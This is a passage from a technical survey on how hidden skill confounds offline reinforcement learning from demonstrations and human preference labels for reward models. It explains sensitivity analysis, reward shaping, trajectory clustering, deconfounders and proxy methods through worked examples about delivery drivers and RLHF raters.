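With 14 variables hidden, the new method scored 62.2, compared with 59.3 for the offline learning algorithm it was based on and 59.6 for behavioural cloning. With nothing deliberately hidden, the new method scored 67.6 and the original algorithm 68.2. The study defines Γ as a ratio of probabilities instead of odds, and by that definition the delivery firm's value is 8. Hiding patients' weight produced a similar value, 8.3, and in that test the new method scored 66.3 to the original algorithm's 65.4, a difference within the margin of error. The new method's advantage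 was clearest under much stronger confounding.

Six clinicians also compared treatment choices for simulated patients without knowing which policy had produced them. They judged whether the choices of the new method, or of the original algorithm, were better than those of behavioural cloning. Their ratings supported the new method. This is evidence that its choices were medically sensible, but the clinicians were judging expected outcomes, and no patient received the treatments.

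A learner that combines several datasets may not need to be so pessimistic about confounding. Liao and colleagues show that one dataset can sometimes supply the instruments, or the recorded traces of a hidden variable, that another lacks. Their learner then needs to allow only for the remaining sampling error.

### Using confounded data as hints

If the learner can practise, it could use the log for guidance and find the true values by experience. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data*, do this with reward shaping, which gives the learner extra rewards for reaching promising states. Each state has a score, φ, called its potential, and the learner receives

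r + φ(s′) − φ(s)

in place of the original reward r. Over a whole episode, the extra terms cancel except for a starting value that the learner can't change. Bad potentials can therefore slow learning down, but they don't change which policy is best.

The optimal value of each state would make a good potential, but a confounded log may give the wrong value. Li and colleagues use an upper bound instead. They use the logged result when the demonstrator took the action in question and assume the best possible result when the demonstrator did something else. For the delivery firm, this gives 0.45 × 84% + 0.55 × 100%, or about 93%, for the shortcut and 81.5% for the safe route. Sensitivity analysis with no limit on Γ would give the same upper bounds, so this method doesn't require choosing a Γ.

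One of their examples has a walking robot and two demonstrators. When the robot is unsteady, it needs to take a step of the right size to recover. Both demonstrators can tell what size is needed, but the learner can't. The competent demonstrator always takes the right step and the incompetent one always takes the wrong one.

| Source of the values | Robot unsteady | Robot steady |
|---|---|---|
| True optimal values for the learner | 5.0 | 5.5 |
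| Competent demonstrator's data | 10 | 10 |
| Incompetent demonstrator's data | −23 | −42 |
| Upper bounds from both datasets | 9.0 | 9.5 |

Steadiness looks irrelevant in the competent demonstrator's data and harmful in the incompetent demonstrator's. The upper bounds are much too high, but the learner is guided by the difference between them, which is correct.

The confounder here is the required step size, which changes randomly at each step, rather than skill, although the demonstrators do differ in skill. The method also calculates a separate bound from each demonstrator's data and takes the lower one, so it requires data grouped by demonstrator. If the log mixed together data from people with different execution skill, the assumptions behind the bound would fail.

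*Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* extends the method to simulated robots with continuous movements. Its neural network only approximates the upper bound, so the guarantee is weaker. Across 18 tasks with some sensor readings hidden, the median score was 9% higher with shaping than without. When the researchers hid four readings of a hopping robot's body and joint angles, shaping didn't help.

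They also compared data from simple, medium and expert demonstrators on one task. Potentials learned from expert data worked best, but a mixture of all three did almost as well, though learning was slightly slower. This suggests that mixed skill does little harm when the learner can practise. The comparison doesn't test hidden execution skill, because the recorded actions were the robots' actual movements.

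### Choosing Γ for skill

Namkoong and colleagues recommend asking experts, such as the doctors who made the decisions, to help choose Γ. This could work well for skill, because Γ depends only on people's habits. A manager who has no idea how much safer experienced drivers are may still know that some drivers nearly always take the shortcut and others hardly ever do.

Another option is to treat a recorded variable as if it were hidden and calculate the Γ it would have produced. In data on critically ill patients, *Doubly valid and doubly sharp sensitivity analysis to unobserved confounding* (2026) found values ranging from 1.07 for a weakened immune system to 35.6 for a measure of blood oxygen. The study then used values between 1.15 and 1.5 in its main analysis, so a hidden variable as important as blood oxygen would have been far above that range.

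*Sensitivity Analysis for Clustered Observational Studies* (2025) leaves out variables that describe whole groups, such as hospitals. This is closer to the problem of skill, since each demonstrator's trips also form a group. A firm could leave out drivers' years of experience, for example. But the study warns that such comparisons can't rule out other hidden confounders. *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025) adds that these comparisons bound the real confounder only under the strong assumption that it resembles the recorded variables.

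*The Hardness of Validating Observational Studies with Experimental Data* (2025) proves that, for a broad class of sensitivity models, experiments can show that Γ is too low but not that it is high enough. If the delivery firm assigned routes at random and found success rates of 65% and 77.5%, it could calculate that Γ must be at least 3.8 to explain the difference from its old log. The true value of 7.4 would also fit, as would 100. The experiment would show which of these two routes is better, but it wouldn't give a safe Γ for analysing others.

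The most direct way to estimate Γ is to record drivers' names for some of the trips and compare each driver's odds of taking the shortcut with the pooled odds. This requires many trips per driver or some grouping of similar drivers, because a single novice who happened never to take the shortcut would make the estimated Γ infinite. The named drivers must also be typical of the rest, and Γ should be set somewhat higher than the estimate from their trips, to allow for things other than skill that drivers notice but that aren't in the log.

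The firm may not need Γ if it knows who drove some of the trips. Suppose it identifies the drivers on 200 trips, half by experts and half by novices, and each group chooses routes and performs as usual. Comparing the routes within each group would put the shortcut 12.5 points behind, with a standard error of about 9 points. Without names, the firm could only place the difference between 35 points behind and 51 points ahead, however large the log and even if it knew the true Γ.

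## Can hidden skill be recovered from the log itself?

A single trip is weak evidence of a driver's skill, but ten trips by the same driver are strong evidence. Even without drivers' names, a delivery log may show where each shift starts and ends, so an analyst can group the trips made by one driver. The analyst could then identify which shifts probably had an expert driver and adjust for skill as if the firm had recorded it.

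### Sorting shifts into groups

Suppose the delivery log is divided into ten-trip shifts, each worked by one unnamed driver, and the drivers' habits and success rates are the same as before. If all drivers were alike, each would take the shortcut on 45% of trips, and 47% of shifts would contain four or five shortcuts. With the real mix of drivers, only about 2% of shifts do, because experts average eight shortcuts a shift and novices average one. If the log didn't show which trips shared a driver, this pattern would be lost, and the log would fit identical drivers as well as it fits the real mix.

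*Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding*, by Kausik, Lu and colleagues, shows how much this persistence matters. If a hidden variable is redrawn at every step, two different worlds can produce identical logs even though the target policy is worth far more in one than in the other, and no amount of data will tell them apart. If the variable stays fixed throughout each trajectory, an analyst with enough data can get the right answer, under some conditions. The method sorts the trajectories into groups that seem to share a hidden value, runs an ordinary off-policy evaluation within each group, and averages the results by group size:

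V(π) ≈ Σₖ (nₖ / n) · Vₖ(π)

where nₖ of the n trajectories are in group k, and Vₖ(π) is the target policy's estimated value in that group.

An analyst who knew both groups' habits would count a ten-trip shift as an expert's if it had at least five shortcuts, and a three-trip shift if it had at least two. Comparing the routes within the resulting groups and then averaging gives these estimates in a large log:

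| Trips per shift | Shifts in the wrong group | Shortcut | Safe route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | no estimate | no estimate |
| 3 | 7% | 70.2% | 76.5% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 65.5% | 77.4% |
| True value for the average driver | – | 65% | 77.5% |

Three trips per person are enough to rank the routes correctly. With only one, the best guess is that everyone who took the shortcut is an expert and everyone who took the safe route is a novice. Each group then contains only one route, so the routes can't be compared within either group.

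The last step averages over the groups, so it gives a value for the pool of drivers. The separate group values may be more useful to a learner with its own execution skill. Kausik and colleagues mention that one could learn one policy per group, then try out the demonstrators' policies for a while to find out which group a new case belongs to. A robot could use this to find out whether it drives more like the experts or the novices, though it may resemble neither.

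### What the sorting requires

The guarantee for this method assumes a fixed number of distinct groups, whose habits and surroundings don't change during a trajectory. Any two groups must also differ in what happens after some recorded action that both take fairly often. Execution skill can meet this condition, since "drive on" at the bridge works better for experts than for novices. Skill that affects only the recorded choices can't meet it, but this matters less because one-step learning doesn't need to know who acted in that case. A bigger problem is that skill usually comes in degrees. If drivers range smoothly from poor to excellent, the boundary between groups is arbitrary, and some confounding remains inside each group.

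Trajectories must also be long. Kausik and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this requirement, using an example where the groups behave identically until they reach a distant part of the task. Recordings that stop before that part look the same for both groups, but the target policy's value can still be very different. In robotics, this could happen if only fitting a part took skill and the recordings showed people reaching for the part but ended before they fitted it.

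In *Near-Optimal Clustering in Mixture of Markov Chains*, Lee, Jedra and colleagues (2025) work out how long sequences of states without actions must be to group them accurately. The lowest achievable error falls exponentially with length, at a rate that depends on how different the two most similar groups are. They also criticise Kausik and colleagues' clustering procedure, which requires the number of groups and the size of the differences between them in advance. If the sequences visit all states about equally often, the length that procedure needs grows with the cube of the number of states, compared with the square for the procedure Lee and colleagues propose. Their procedure makes a rough first sort, estimates each group's transition probabilities from the result, and then moves each sequence to the group that makes it most probable.

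The three-trip shifts in the table were an easy case because the analyst already knew what experts and novices do. Learning their behavior from short records is much harder. *Variational Markov chain mixtures with automatic component selection* (2024) cites a method that needed 100 million sequences of length three to get the error below 10%.

The evidence for using clustering to evaluate policies comes from the sepsis simulator mentioned earlier. Kausik and colleagues used trajectories of 60 steps and hid each patient's diabetes status, which affects how the patient responds throughout treatment. They also hid glucose readings while clustering the patients, because those would have revealed who had diabetes. Their procedure generally led to smaller errors than a standard method that starts from random guesses and repeatedly improves them. This is encouraging for a hidden variable with two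 clear values, but demonstrators' skill rarely divides so clearly, and many robot demonstrations are shorter than 60 steps.

### How badly ordinary evaluation can fail

An evaluation method that ignores the persistence of a hidden variable can be very wrong, even if the variable doesn't influence anyone's choices. Kausik and colleagues prove this for fitted Q-evaluation with a task that has two visible states, one good and one bad. Taking action 1 in the good state earns a point, and nothing else earns points. A hidden switch starts on and stays on only as long as every action has been action 1. While the switch is on, action 1 always leads back to the good state. Once it is off, the chance that the next state is good is 1 in H whatever the action, where H is the number of steps in the task.

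The demonstrator chooses each action by tossing a coin. The target policy always takes action 1, so the switch stays on and the policy earns H points. But in the log, the switch is nearly always off after the first few steps, so fitted Q-evaluation estimates that action 1 seldom leads to the good state. In a task of 1,000 steps, the policy's true value is 1,000, but the estimate is about 11, even with unlimited data. The demonstrator's choices do not depend on the switch, so step-by-step bounds based on Γ would fail to account for this error, as they did for the smaller error caused by fixed skill on the icy road.

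The switch resembles fatigue or a damaged tool more than skill, because it depends on earlier actions. Sorting trajectories into groups wouldn't fix this example either, since the hidden variable changes partway through each one.

### A hidden description of each person and each moment

Clustering assumes that every hidden variable stays the same for a whole shift, but some, such as the weather, may change halfway through. Yu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Two-way Deconfounder for Off-policy Evaluation in Causal Reinforcement Learning*, allow for both kinds. Their method develops an older idea that statisticians have long debated.

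That idea is the deconfounder, which Wang and Blei (2018) proposed in *The Blessings of Multiple Causes* for people who receive several treatments at once, such as a combination of drugs. A statistical model summarises each person's combination in a few hidden numbers, chosen so that the treatments are unrelated to one another among people with the same numbers. The analyst then adjusts for these numbers as if they were the confounder. The method assumes that no hidden confounder affects only one of the treatments. It is attractive because an analyst can check how well the model fits the treatments, but not whether a list of confounders is complete.

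The critics replied in *Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* (2020) that this doesn't follow, because treatments can be unrelated to one another, given the hidden numbers, and still be related to how the person would have fared anyway. Wang and Blei answered in *Towards Clarifying the Theory of the Deconfounder* (2020) that the counterexamples broke the method's assumptions, and they stated those assumptions more exactly. The critics then accepted that the new assumptions are enough to control confounding. Real data may not satisfy them, however. D'Amour had already argued in *Comment: Reflections on the Deconfounder* (2019) that in most settings where people might want to use the method, the data don't determine the causal effect.

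Two of the objections matter a great deal for demonstrations. Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2019), in *Comment on "Blessings of Multiple Causes"*, show that the method breaks down when one treatment affects another. The hidden numbers can then make the treatments look unrelated only by absorbing part of the first treatment's effect, so adjusting for them distorts the effect the analyst wants to measure. Actions in a trajectory nearly always affect later ones. Wang and Blei agree on this point, and their 2019 reply to these critics doesn't recommend the method for time series.

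The other objection is about overlap. If the treatments reveal the hidden variable exactly, everyone who received a given combination of treatments has the same hidden value, so the analyst can't see how that combination would work for anyone else. One-trip shifts had a similar problem. Longer shifts avoid it when the question is about single trips, because ten trips identify an expert with near certainty, but most experts' shifts still include both routes.

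The two-way method gives each trajectory i a list of numbers, uᵢ, and each time step t another list, wₜ. One neural network uses both lists, together with the recorded state and action, to predict the reward and the next state. Another uses the lists and the state to predict the action. Training adjusts the lists and the networks together to minimise

(1 − α) · (error in predicting results) + α · (error in predicting actions)

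where α is a number between 0 and 1. The model represents the effect of each action on the next state directly, so the lists don't have to absorb it. For 1,000 trajectories of 50 steps, the method learns 1,050 lists, while a hidden variable that could differ for every person at every step would need 50,000. The analyst then simulates the target policy from each trajectory's starting state, using that trajectory's own list, and averages the results. As with clustering, this gives an average over the people in the log.

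### How well the two-way method works

Yu and colleagues first tested the method on two simulations that satisfied its assumptions. In one, the hidden variables affected both a yes-or-no action and its reward. In the other, simulated cancer patients belonged to three hidden groups that responded differently to chemotherapy and radiotherapy, and another hidden influence, shared by all patients, rose and fell over time. The two-way method usually had the smallest error in the first simulation and always did in the second. Removing either kind of list made it much less accurate. Learning from the actions as well as the results helped in the first simulation but hurt in the second. This is a little surprising, because a hidden variable that affects a person's choices should be easier to infer when those choices are used.

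The results on real data are less impressive. Yu and colleagues used records of 3,707 intensive-care patients to test predictions of the next observation and reward. The average error was 0.251 for the two-way method and 0.252 for a similar model with no hidden variables, a difference far smaller than the margin of error. Both models also sensibly rated a treatment policy tailored to the patient above three cruder ones, but nobody knows the policies' true values.

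The main difficulty with applying the method to skill is that it excludes hidden variables that are specific to both a person and a moment. Say Ana and Ben both start out succeeding on 40% of their trips. After 50 trips, Ana succeeds on 80% and Ben still on 40%. In the simplest version of the model, the person's number and the moment's number add up:

skill of person i at time t = uᵢ + wₜ

Ana's progress would mean that wₜ had risen by 40 points, and Ben's lack of progress would mean that it hadn't changed. The same contradiction arises if Ana grasps well and pours badly while Ben does the opposite. Yu and colleagues' proof that the predictions converge on the truth is also for this simple version.

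The neural network can combine uᵢ with the time step in ways other than addition. If uᵢ contains several numbers, one could represent a person's rate of learning and another their skill at pouring. The network might therefore account for steady learning at individual rates, or for subtasks that everyone does in the same order. It would still have trouble with someone who improves suddenly, or who starts an unrecorded subtask at a time of their own choosing. The method also requires people to share the same conditions at each time step, as drivers do when a storm hits at noon. Step 12 of one robot demonstration may have nothing in common with step 12 of another.

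When Yu and colleagues deliberately broke the assumption in the first simulation, the method lost its advantage only when the assumption failed completely, but in the cancer simulation it beat the other methods only when the assumption held exactly. As a partial check, they suggest adding the learned lists to the recorded state and testing whether the past still helps to predict what comes next, which would mean that the lists miss something hidden.

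### Using other traces of skill

A firm may have indirect evidence of skill, such as a test score. A measured trace of a hidden variable is called a proxy. Suppose each row of the original 1,000-trip log shows whether the driver had passed a driving test and whether an instructor had corrected them a little or a lot during training. Experts pass the test 80% of the time and novices 30%, while 80% of experts and 40% of novices needed few corrections. The firm knows none of these percentages, and doesn't know who is an expert. It sees only this:

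| Route and corrections in training | Trips | Successful | Driver had passed the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut, few | 340 | 296 (87.1%) | 262 (77.1%) |
| Shortcut, many | 110 | 84 (76.4%) | 73 (66.4%) |
| Safe route, few | 260 | 184 (70.8%) | 118 (45.4%) |
| Safe route, many | 290 | 181 (62.4%) | 97 (33.4%) |

Comparing only drivers with the same test result and the same level of corrections still ranks the routes wrongly, because neither proxy measures skill accurately enough. This comparison gives 80% for the shortcut and 69% for the safe route, only slightly better than the original 84% and 66%.

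Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016), in *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder*, show how to use one proxy to correct for the errors in the other. The analyst looks for a bridge function, h, which gives each test result a score so that the average score matches the success rate in every row of the table. For the shortcut, that means solving two equations:

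0.771 · h(pass) + 0.229 · h(fail) = 0.871

0.664 · h(pass) + 0.336 · h(fail) = 0.764

The solution is h(pass) = 1.10 and h(fail) = 0.10. These aren't probabilities, so it doesn't matter that one is above 1. They work because they also average out to the true success rate for each kind of driver. Experts pass 80% of the time, which gives 0.8 × 1.10 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 90%, and the same sum for novices gives 40%. The mix of drivers is the only thing that separates the rows for a given route, so scores that are right for both kinds of driver are right for any mix. Across the whole log, 55% of trips had a driver who had passed, so the value of the shortcut is

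0.55 × 1.10 + 0.45 × 0.10 = 65%

For the safe route, the scores are 1.09 and 0.39, and the value is 77.5%. Both values are correct for the average driver, and the firm didn't have to find out which drivers were experts or how reliable the test was.

This method loses precision because the pass rates in the two shortcut rows differ by only 11 points, so small chance errors in the table cause large errors in the scores. With 1,000 trips, the estimated difference between the routes would have a standard error of about 13 points, which is as large as the difference. Knowing who drove on just 200 trips gave a standard error of about 9 points.

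### Would the available proxies work?

The method needs both proxies to vary with skill and to have at least as many categories as there are levels of skill. An analyst can use the log to confirm that the two proxies are related on each route, as they are in the table. Whether other conditions hold depends on how the proxies came about. Among equally skilled drivers, the test result must be unrelated to the corrections and to the choice of route. Among equally skilled drivers on the same route, the corrections must be unrelated to success. *Automating the Selection of Proxy Variables of Unmeasured Confounders* (2024) notes that the validity of each proxy depends on the other, so an analyst has to judge them as a pair.

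A test taken before the job starts is a good candidate. If the firm encourages drivers who passed to use the shortcut, the test result affects the route, so it can't have the role it had above. It could swap roles with the corrections, though, because the other proxy is allowed to influence the action. If the firm banned everyone who failed from the shortcut, neither arrangement would work, because every shortcut trip would have the same test result. If the same instructor marked the test and made the corrections, the instructor's leniency would link the two proxies for reasons unrelated to skill.

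Corrections made during the trip are a poor proxy for the driver's skill because they may save the parcel. The trip's completion time is also a poor proxy because it depends on the route and helps determine whether the parcel counts as on time. The driver's earlier time on a standard practice course would be better. Any proxy must also measure the relevant skill. A robot operator's score in a grasping test may be a poor measure of how well they pour, so if both skills matter, the analyst needs proxies for both.

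One proxy is enough if its error rates are known, as Vollmer, Pfister and Weichwald (2026) show in *Identifying Causal Effects Using a Single Proxy Variable*. If the firm knew that 80% of experts and 30% of novices pass the test, it could calculate how many trips each group made. Of the 450 shortcut trips, 335 had a driver who had passed, as expected from 400 expert trips and 50 novice trips. Of the 380 successful shortcut trips, 294 had a driver who had passed, as expected from 360 expert trips and 20 novice trips. The success rates on the shortcut are therefore 90% for experts and 40% for novices. The firm could learn the error rates by testing a few drivers whose skill it already knows, as long as other experts and novices pass at the same rates.

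Hidden skill can't be recovered from the log if different skill levels produce the same recorded behavior. For example, completion time might not distinguish experts from the worst novices if both finish quickly, the experts because they are good and the novices because they are reckless.

Long tasks need a bridge function for every decision. *Proximal Reinforcement Learning* (Bennett and Kallus, 2021) treats a trajectory as a nested series of proxy problems, one per step. *A Minimax Learning Approach to Off-Policy Evaluation* (Shi, Uehara and colleagues, 2021) uses two kinds of bridge function, one that serves as an action value and another that serves as an importance weight. *Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Actions Under Unmeasured Confounding* (2025) extends the approach to continuous actions such as steering angles. These methods still assume that the proxies carry enough information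 about the hidden variable, which is hard to verify.

The proxies can come from the trajectory itself. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes a medical example that uses a patient's earlier and current observations as the two proxies. The method ranked policies correctly in 82% to 100% of test cases where simpler estimates failed. Two methods of this kind were badly biased in the simulations by Yu and colleagues, but those simulations were built to suit the two-way method.

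For skill, the earlier proxy could be how steadily a driver took the last few bends, and the later one how steadily they are driving now. Both reflect the driver's skill, but a driver who swerved earlier may already have broken the parcel, in which case the earlier proxy affects the result directly. For the method to work, the log would have to record the parcel's condition after each bend.

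## Is a rater's skill a confounder or only a source of error?

Demonstrators choose the actions they take, but raters usually judge whatever a developer's software sends them. If the software picks the rater at random, the rater's skill doesn't affect which responses get compared, so it can't be a confounder, however much it affects the verdict.

Unskilled raters can still spoil the data without any confounding. Some pay little attention to quality, which adds noise. Others reward something other than quality, such as length, which is systematic error. Confounding requires that a rater's skill also affects which comparisons they judge. The mixture formula for demonstrators has a counterpart that separates these problems:

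p(a₁ preferred | x, a₁, a₂) = Σₕ P(h | x, a₁, a₂) · pₕ(a₁ preferred | x, a₁, a₂)

Here h is the rater. The last factor is that rater's chance of choosing a₁, which both noise and systematic error distort. The factor before it is the mix of raters who judged this comparison. This mix is the same for every comparison under random assignment but varies when there is confounding.

### Noise shrinks the gaps

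Researchers usually describe a noisy rater with a single number, β, which multiplies the difference in reward. In the version that *The Expertise Problem* (2022) uses, the chance of preferring a₁ is

1 / (1 + exp(−β · [ r(x, a₁) − r(x, a₂) ]))

This β is one number per rater and is unrelated to βₕ(a | s), which stood for a demonstrator's habits. With β = 1, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, and a rater picks a response that is one point better 73% of the time. With β = 0.25 the figure is 56%, with β = 0 the rater chooses at random, and with β = −1 the rater picks the better response only 27% of the time. Liu and colleagues describe β as a measure of reliability or expertise. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that the share of correct labels depends on how much the responses differ as well as on the rater's ability. For example, a rater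 with β = 0.25 who compares responses four points apart is as accurate as one with β = 1 who compares responses one point apart.

Suppose half of the labels come from raters with β = 1 and half from raters with β = 0.25, and the software assigns comparisons at random. If one response is one point better, raters pick it 65% of the time, and fitting a model with β = 1 for everyone gives a gap of 0.60. If it is two points better, they pick it 75% of the time, and the estimated gap is 1.11. More labels won't recover the true gaps. But every rater with a positive β picks the better response more than half the time, so the average is also above half, and pooling can't reverse the order within a pair.

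Smaller gaps are a fairly mild problem. RLHF usually penalises a model for moving away from its starting point, so a reward model with smaller gaps makes the language model change less than it should. An analyst who knows each rater's β can avoid this. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) proves that asking random questions of raters with positive, finite β eventually reveals the true reward, if the calculation uses each rater's own β. A rater with β = 0 does no harm in that calculation, because their answers carry no weight.

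Keeping the order within each pair doesn't guarantee the right order overall. Suppose the true rewards of four responses are W = 0, X = 2, Y = 4 and Z = 5, and the same mixed pool compares X with W, Y with X, and Z with W. The inferred gaps are 1.11, 1.11 and 2.04, so Y gets a score of 2.21 and Z gets 2.04. Y scores higher even though Z is better, because large gaps shrink proportionally more than small ones and Y's score is the sum of two small gaps. If the pool had compared all six pairs equally often, the ranking would have been right.

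### Systematic error can reverse a pair

Suppose a short response is one point better than a long one. Half of the raters judge only quality, with β = 1, and choose the short response 73% of the time. The other half add three points for length, so they choose the short response 12% of the time. Under random assignment, the short response wins 43% of comparisons, and the reward model scores the long one 0.30 points higher. The reward model ranks the long response higher whenever the raters who like length supply more than about 38% of the labels.

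No single value of β describes these raters well, because they look like excellent judges when the better response is longer but seem to prefer the worse response when the better one is shorter.

Length seems to sway real judgements a great deal. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators preferred the higher-quality of two outputs 66.9% of the time. The researchers then rewrote the lower-quality outputs to reverse which was longer, and asked returning annotators to judge 300 such pairs. They estimate that about 66% of the original advantage over chance was associated with length. On that estimate, annotators would have preferred the better output only about 56% of the time based on quality alone. The overall preference did not depend on any one annotator, since leaving out each in turn gave rates between 66.1% and 67.5%.

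*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the preferred answers to clinical cases were systematically longer, and that preference was negatively associated with the qualities that matter most for safety. This was true for both short and long case descriptions.

Raters can also share an error because checking facts takes effort. When the AI company Anthropic collected HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset, its crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022). Adding more raters who don't click the links wouldn't correct this error.

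Working conditions might also push many raters in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stress from tasks such as labelling disturbing content could change which responses people reward, though they have not yet tested this. They point out that individual effects average out if they are independent and centred on the right answer, but a persistent shift in the whole pool does not. They call such a shift a "rater state confound", but under the definition used here it is systematic error, unless stressed raters also judge different comparisons from everyone else.

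*A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) also uses the word "confounding", applying it to the annotator's identity. It describes two people who like their coffee at different temperatures. A system that pools their choices without recording who made them learns to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither enjoys. The two people have different preferences, but the example doesn't require them to taste different cups. Recording their names would help, even though neither person is making a mistake and nothing has distorted which cups each person tastes.

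### Assignment alone can reverse a ranking

Now suppose that every rater has a positive β and rewards nothing but quality. Three responses have true rewards of B = 0, A = 1 and C = 2. One rater has β = 1 and another has β = 0.25, and the reward model assumes β = 1 for both. The result depends on who judges which pair:

| Who judges what | A's score | C's score |
|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 1 | 2 |
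| Both raters judge both pairs equally often | 0.60 | 1.11 |
| β = 1 judges A and B; β = 0.25 judges C and B | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| β = 0.25 judges A and B; β = 1 judges C and B | 0.25 | 2.00 |

In the third row, the reward model ranks A above C, although C is actually twice as far above B as A is. The attentive rater picks A over B 73% of the time, while the inattentive one picks C over B only 62% of the time, and the model infers a smaller gap from the weaker majority. In the last row, the order is right, but the gap between A and C is 1.75 instead of 1. As with the delivery drivers, confounding can exaggerate a true difference as well as reverse one.

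A sensible manager might choose the harmful assignment. A and B are harder to tell apart than C and B because they are closer in quality, so it seems reasonable to give that pair to the better judge. This makes hard comparisons look as clear as easy ones, or clearer.

This matters even if the three responses answer different prompts. Suppose A differs from B by including a useful example, and C differs from B by getting a calculation right. A reward model that learns from features of the text would assign 1 point to a useful example and 0.5 to a correct calculation. It would then apply those values to other prompts, and a language model trained on its scores would favour examples over correct calculations.

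Each pair in the table still has the right winner, whereas confounding in the demonstrations made the shortcut look better than the safe route. A driver tries one route at a time, so skill can improve the results of only one route. A rater sees both responses at once, and a low β weakens the preference without reversing it.

That protection applies to the raw votes, but fitting one model to several pairs can remove it. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example in which A beats both B and C by the same narrow margin, and B beats C by five times that margin, measured in log odds. If the margins are small and each pair appears equally often, the Bradley–Terry scores are about 2.7 for A and 3.3 for B, in units of the narrow margin with C at zero, so B ranks above A despite losing to it. Sending the B–C pair to unusually attentive raters could produce such margins.

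*Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) cites earlier evidence that unrecognised differences between raters can significantly distort a learned reward. The table suggests that the size of the distortion depends heavily on how raters are assigned. An analyst who knew both values of β could divide each inferred gap by the corresponding β and recover the gaps of 1 and 2 even from the third row, but finding β without knowing the right answers is a separate problem.

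### How skill comes to affect the comparisons

Random assignment would rule all this out, but many preference datasets don't use it. The most obvious exceptions are datasets where raters write their own prompts, as HH-RLHF's crowdworkers did. Its developers decided which crowdworkers to keep based on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were. They conjectured that people who wrote well and started more interesting discussions would also be better judges of the responses. If they were right, skill affected both the prompts and the labels, which makes it a confounder.

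The models changed during the project, and the developers expect that the quality of their crowdworkers also rose. If so, better raters judged a larger share of the later models' responses. The developers mention that this complicates the evaluation of their training method. They also suspect that experienced workers drifted towards more esoteric conversations because the instructions discouraged repetition.

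The best evidence on who asks about what comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), the source of the earlier example about South Africa's president. Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models on subjects of their choice. The researchers sorted most of the opening prompts into 22 topics and tested whether characteristics such as age, gender and religion predicted the topic. After they controlled for the type of conversation each person had selected, 11% of the associations were significant at a level where chance alone would produce about 1%. Older people, for example, asked more about elections and travel.

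Kirk and colleagues therefore warn that topic can confound comparisons between models. If men ask more about aliens and one model answers those questions poorly, men will seem to dislike that model. But they also found plenty of overlap in what different groups asked about. In 84% of small clusters of similar prompts, the participants were at least as diverse as a random draw would have been. Seven religious and seven irreligious people wrote the prompts in one cluster about whether God exists. These results concern raters' identity rather than their skill, so they show that confounding through topic is possible but not how much skill contributes to it.

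When a product collects feedback from its own users, they are almost necessarily rating answers to prompts they wrote. *Users as Annotators* (2025) considers a system that shows users two answers in their own chats and records which one they click, and notes that nobody controls the quality of those clicks. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* describes a ranking of language models based only on the hardest prompts from expert users. Because people on LMArena vote on answers to their own prompts, the expert ranking differs from the general one in both its voters and its questions. A model could rank higher among experts because it handles hard questions better or because experts notice more.

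Developers also route difficult work to experts on purpose. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of about 40,000 comparisons by more than 6,400 annotators. Rating science questions required a relevant degree, rating code required experience as a software engineer, and rating responses in other languages required fluency in them. This surely improves the labels, but it also means the subject of a comparison largely determines who judges it.

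The dataset contains an example of this ambiguity. Raters compared two responses on a scale that ran from the first being "much better" to the second being "much better". Their verdicts on general, science and coding tasks clustered around a clear preference for one response, while those on multilingual tasks clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that the company that supplied the raters for the first three kinds of task may have trained them to give stronger verdicts, since a different company supplied the multilingual raters. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, leaving less difference between the responses. The coding prompts came from the same collection as the multilingual ones, and raters still gave strong verdicts on them, which slightly favours the first explanation. But coding may be harder, and the two explanations can't be separated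 when each group of raters sees only its own kind of task.

Routing can be more elaborate. *Predicting Annotation Difficulty to Improve Task Routing and Model Performance* (2019) estimates how hard each biomedical text is to label, and finds that experts agree with one another considerably more than crowdworkers do. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) chooses the conversation and the rater together, and gives each rater a separate β for each subject. Assignment therefore depends on skill by design, which does no harm there because the method assumes that every β is known and accounts for it. Anyone who reused the labels without the β values would have a confounded dataset. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that rater IDs are not reliably available and that detailed routing records are often missing.

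Raters' own choices can also affect which tasks their labels cover. HelpSteer3's instructions tell everyone outside the coding group to flag and skip tasks that require writing or understanding non-trivial code. HH-RLHF left out comparisons in which the worker expressed only the weakest available preference. If careful raters were more willing to report that two responses were nearly equal, careless raters contributed a disproportionate share of the close comparisons that remained.

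When feedback is voluntary, most people usually skip it. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) cites a deployed system whose quality was estimated at 34% from raw user feedback and 83% after correction, mainly because people tend to give feedback when something has gone wrong. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) similarly notes that users often copy text from a good factual answer but rarely do so in open conversation. In both cases, the model's response affects whether users give feedback. Skill becomes a confounder only if experts and novices also differ in what they skip. That seems likely, but neither paper measures it.

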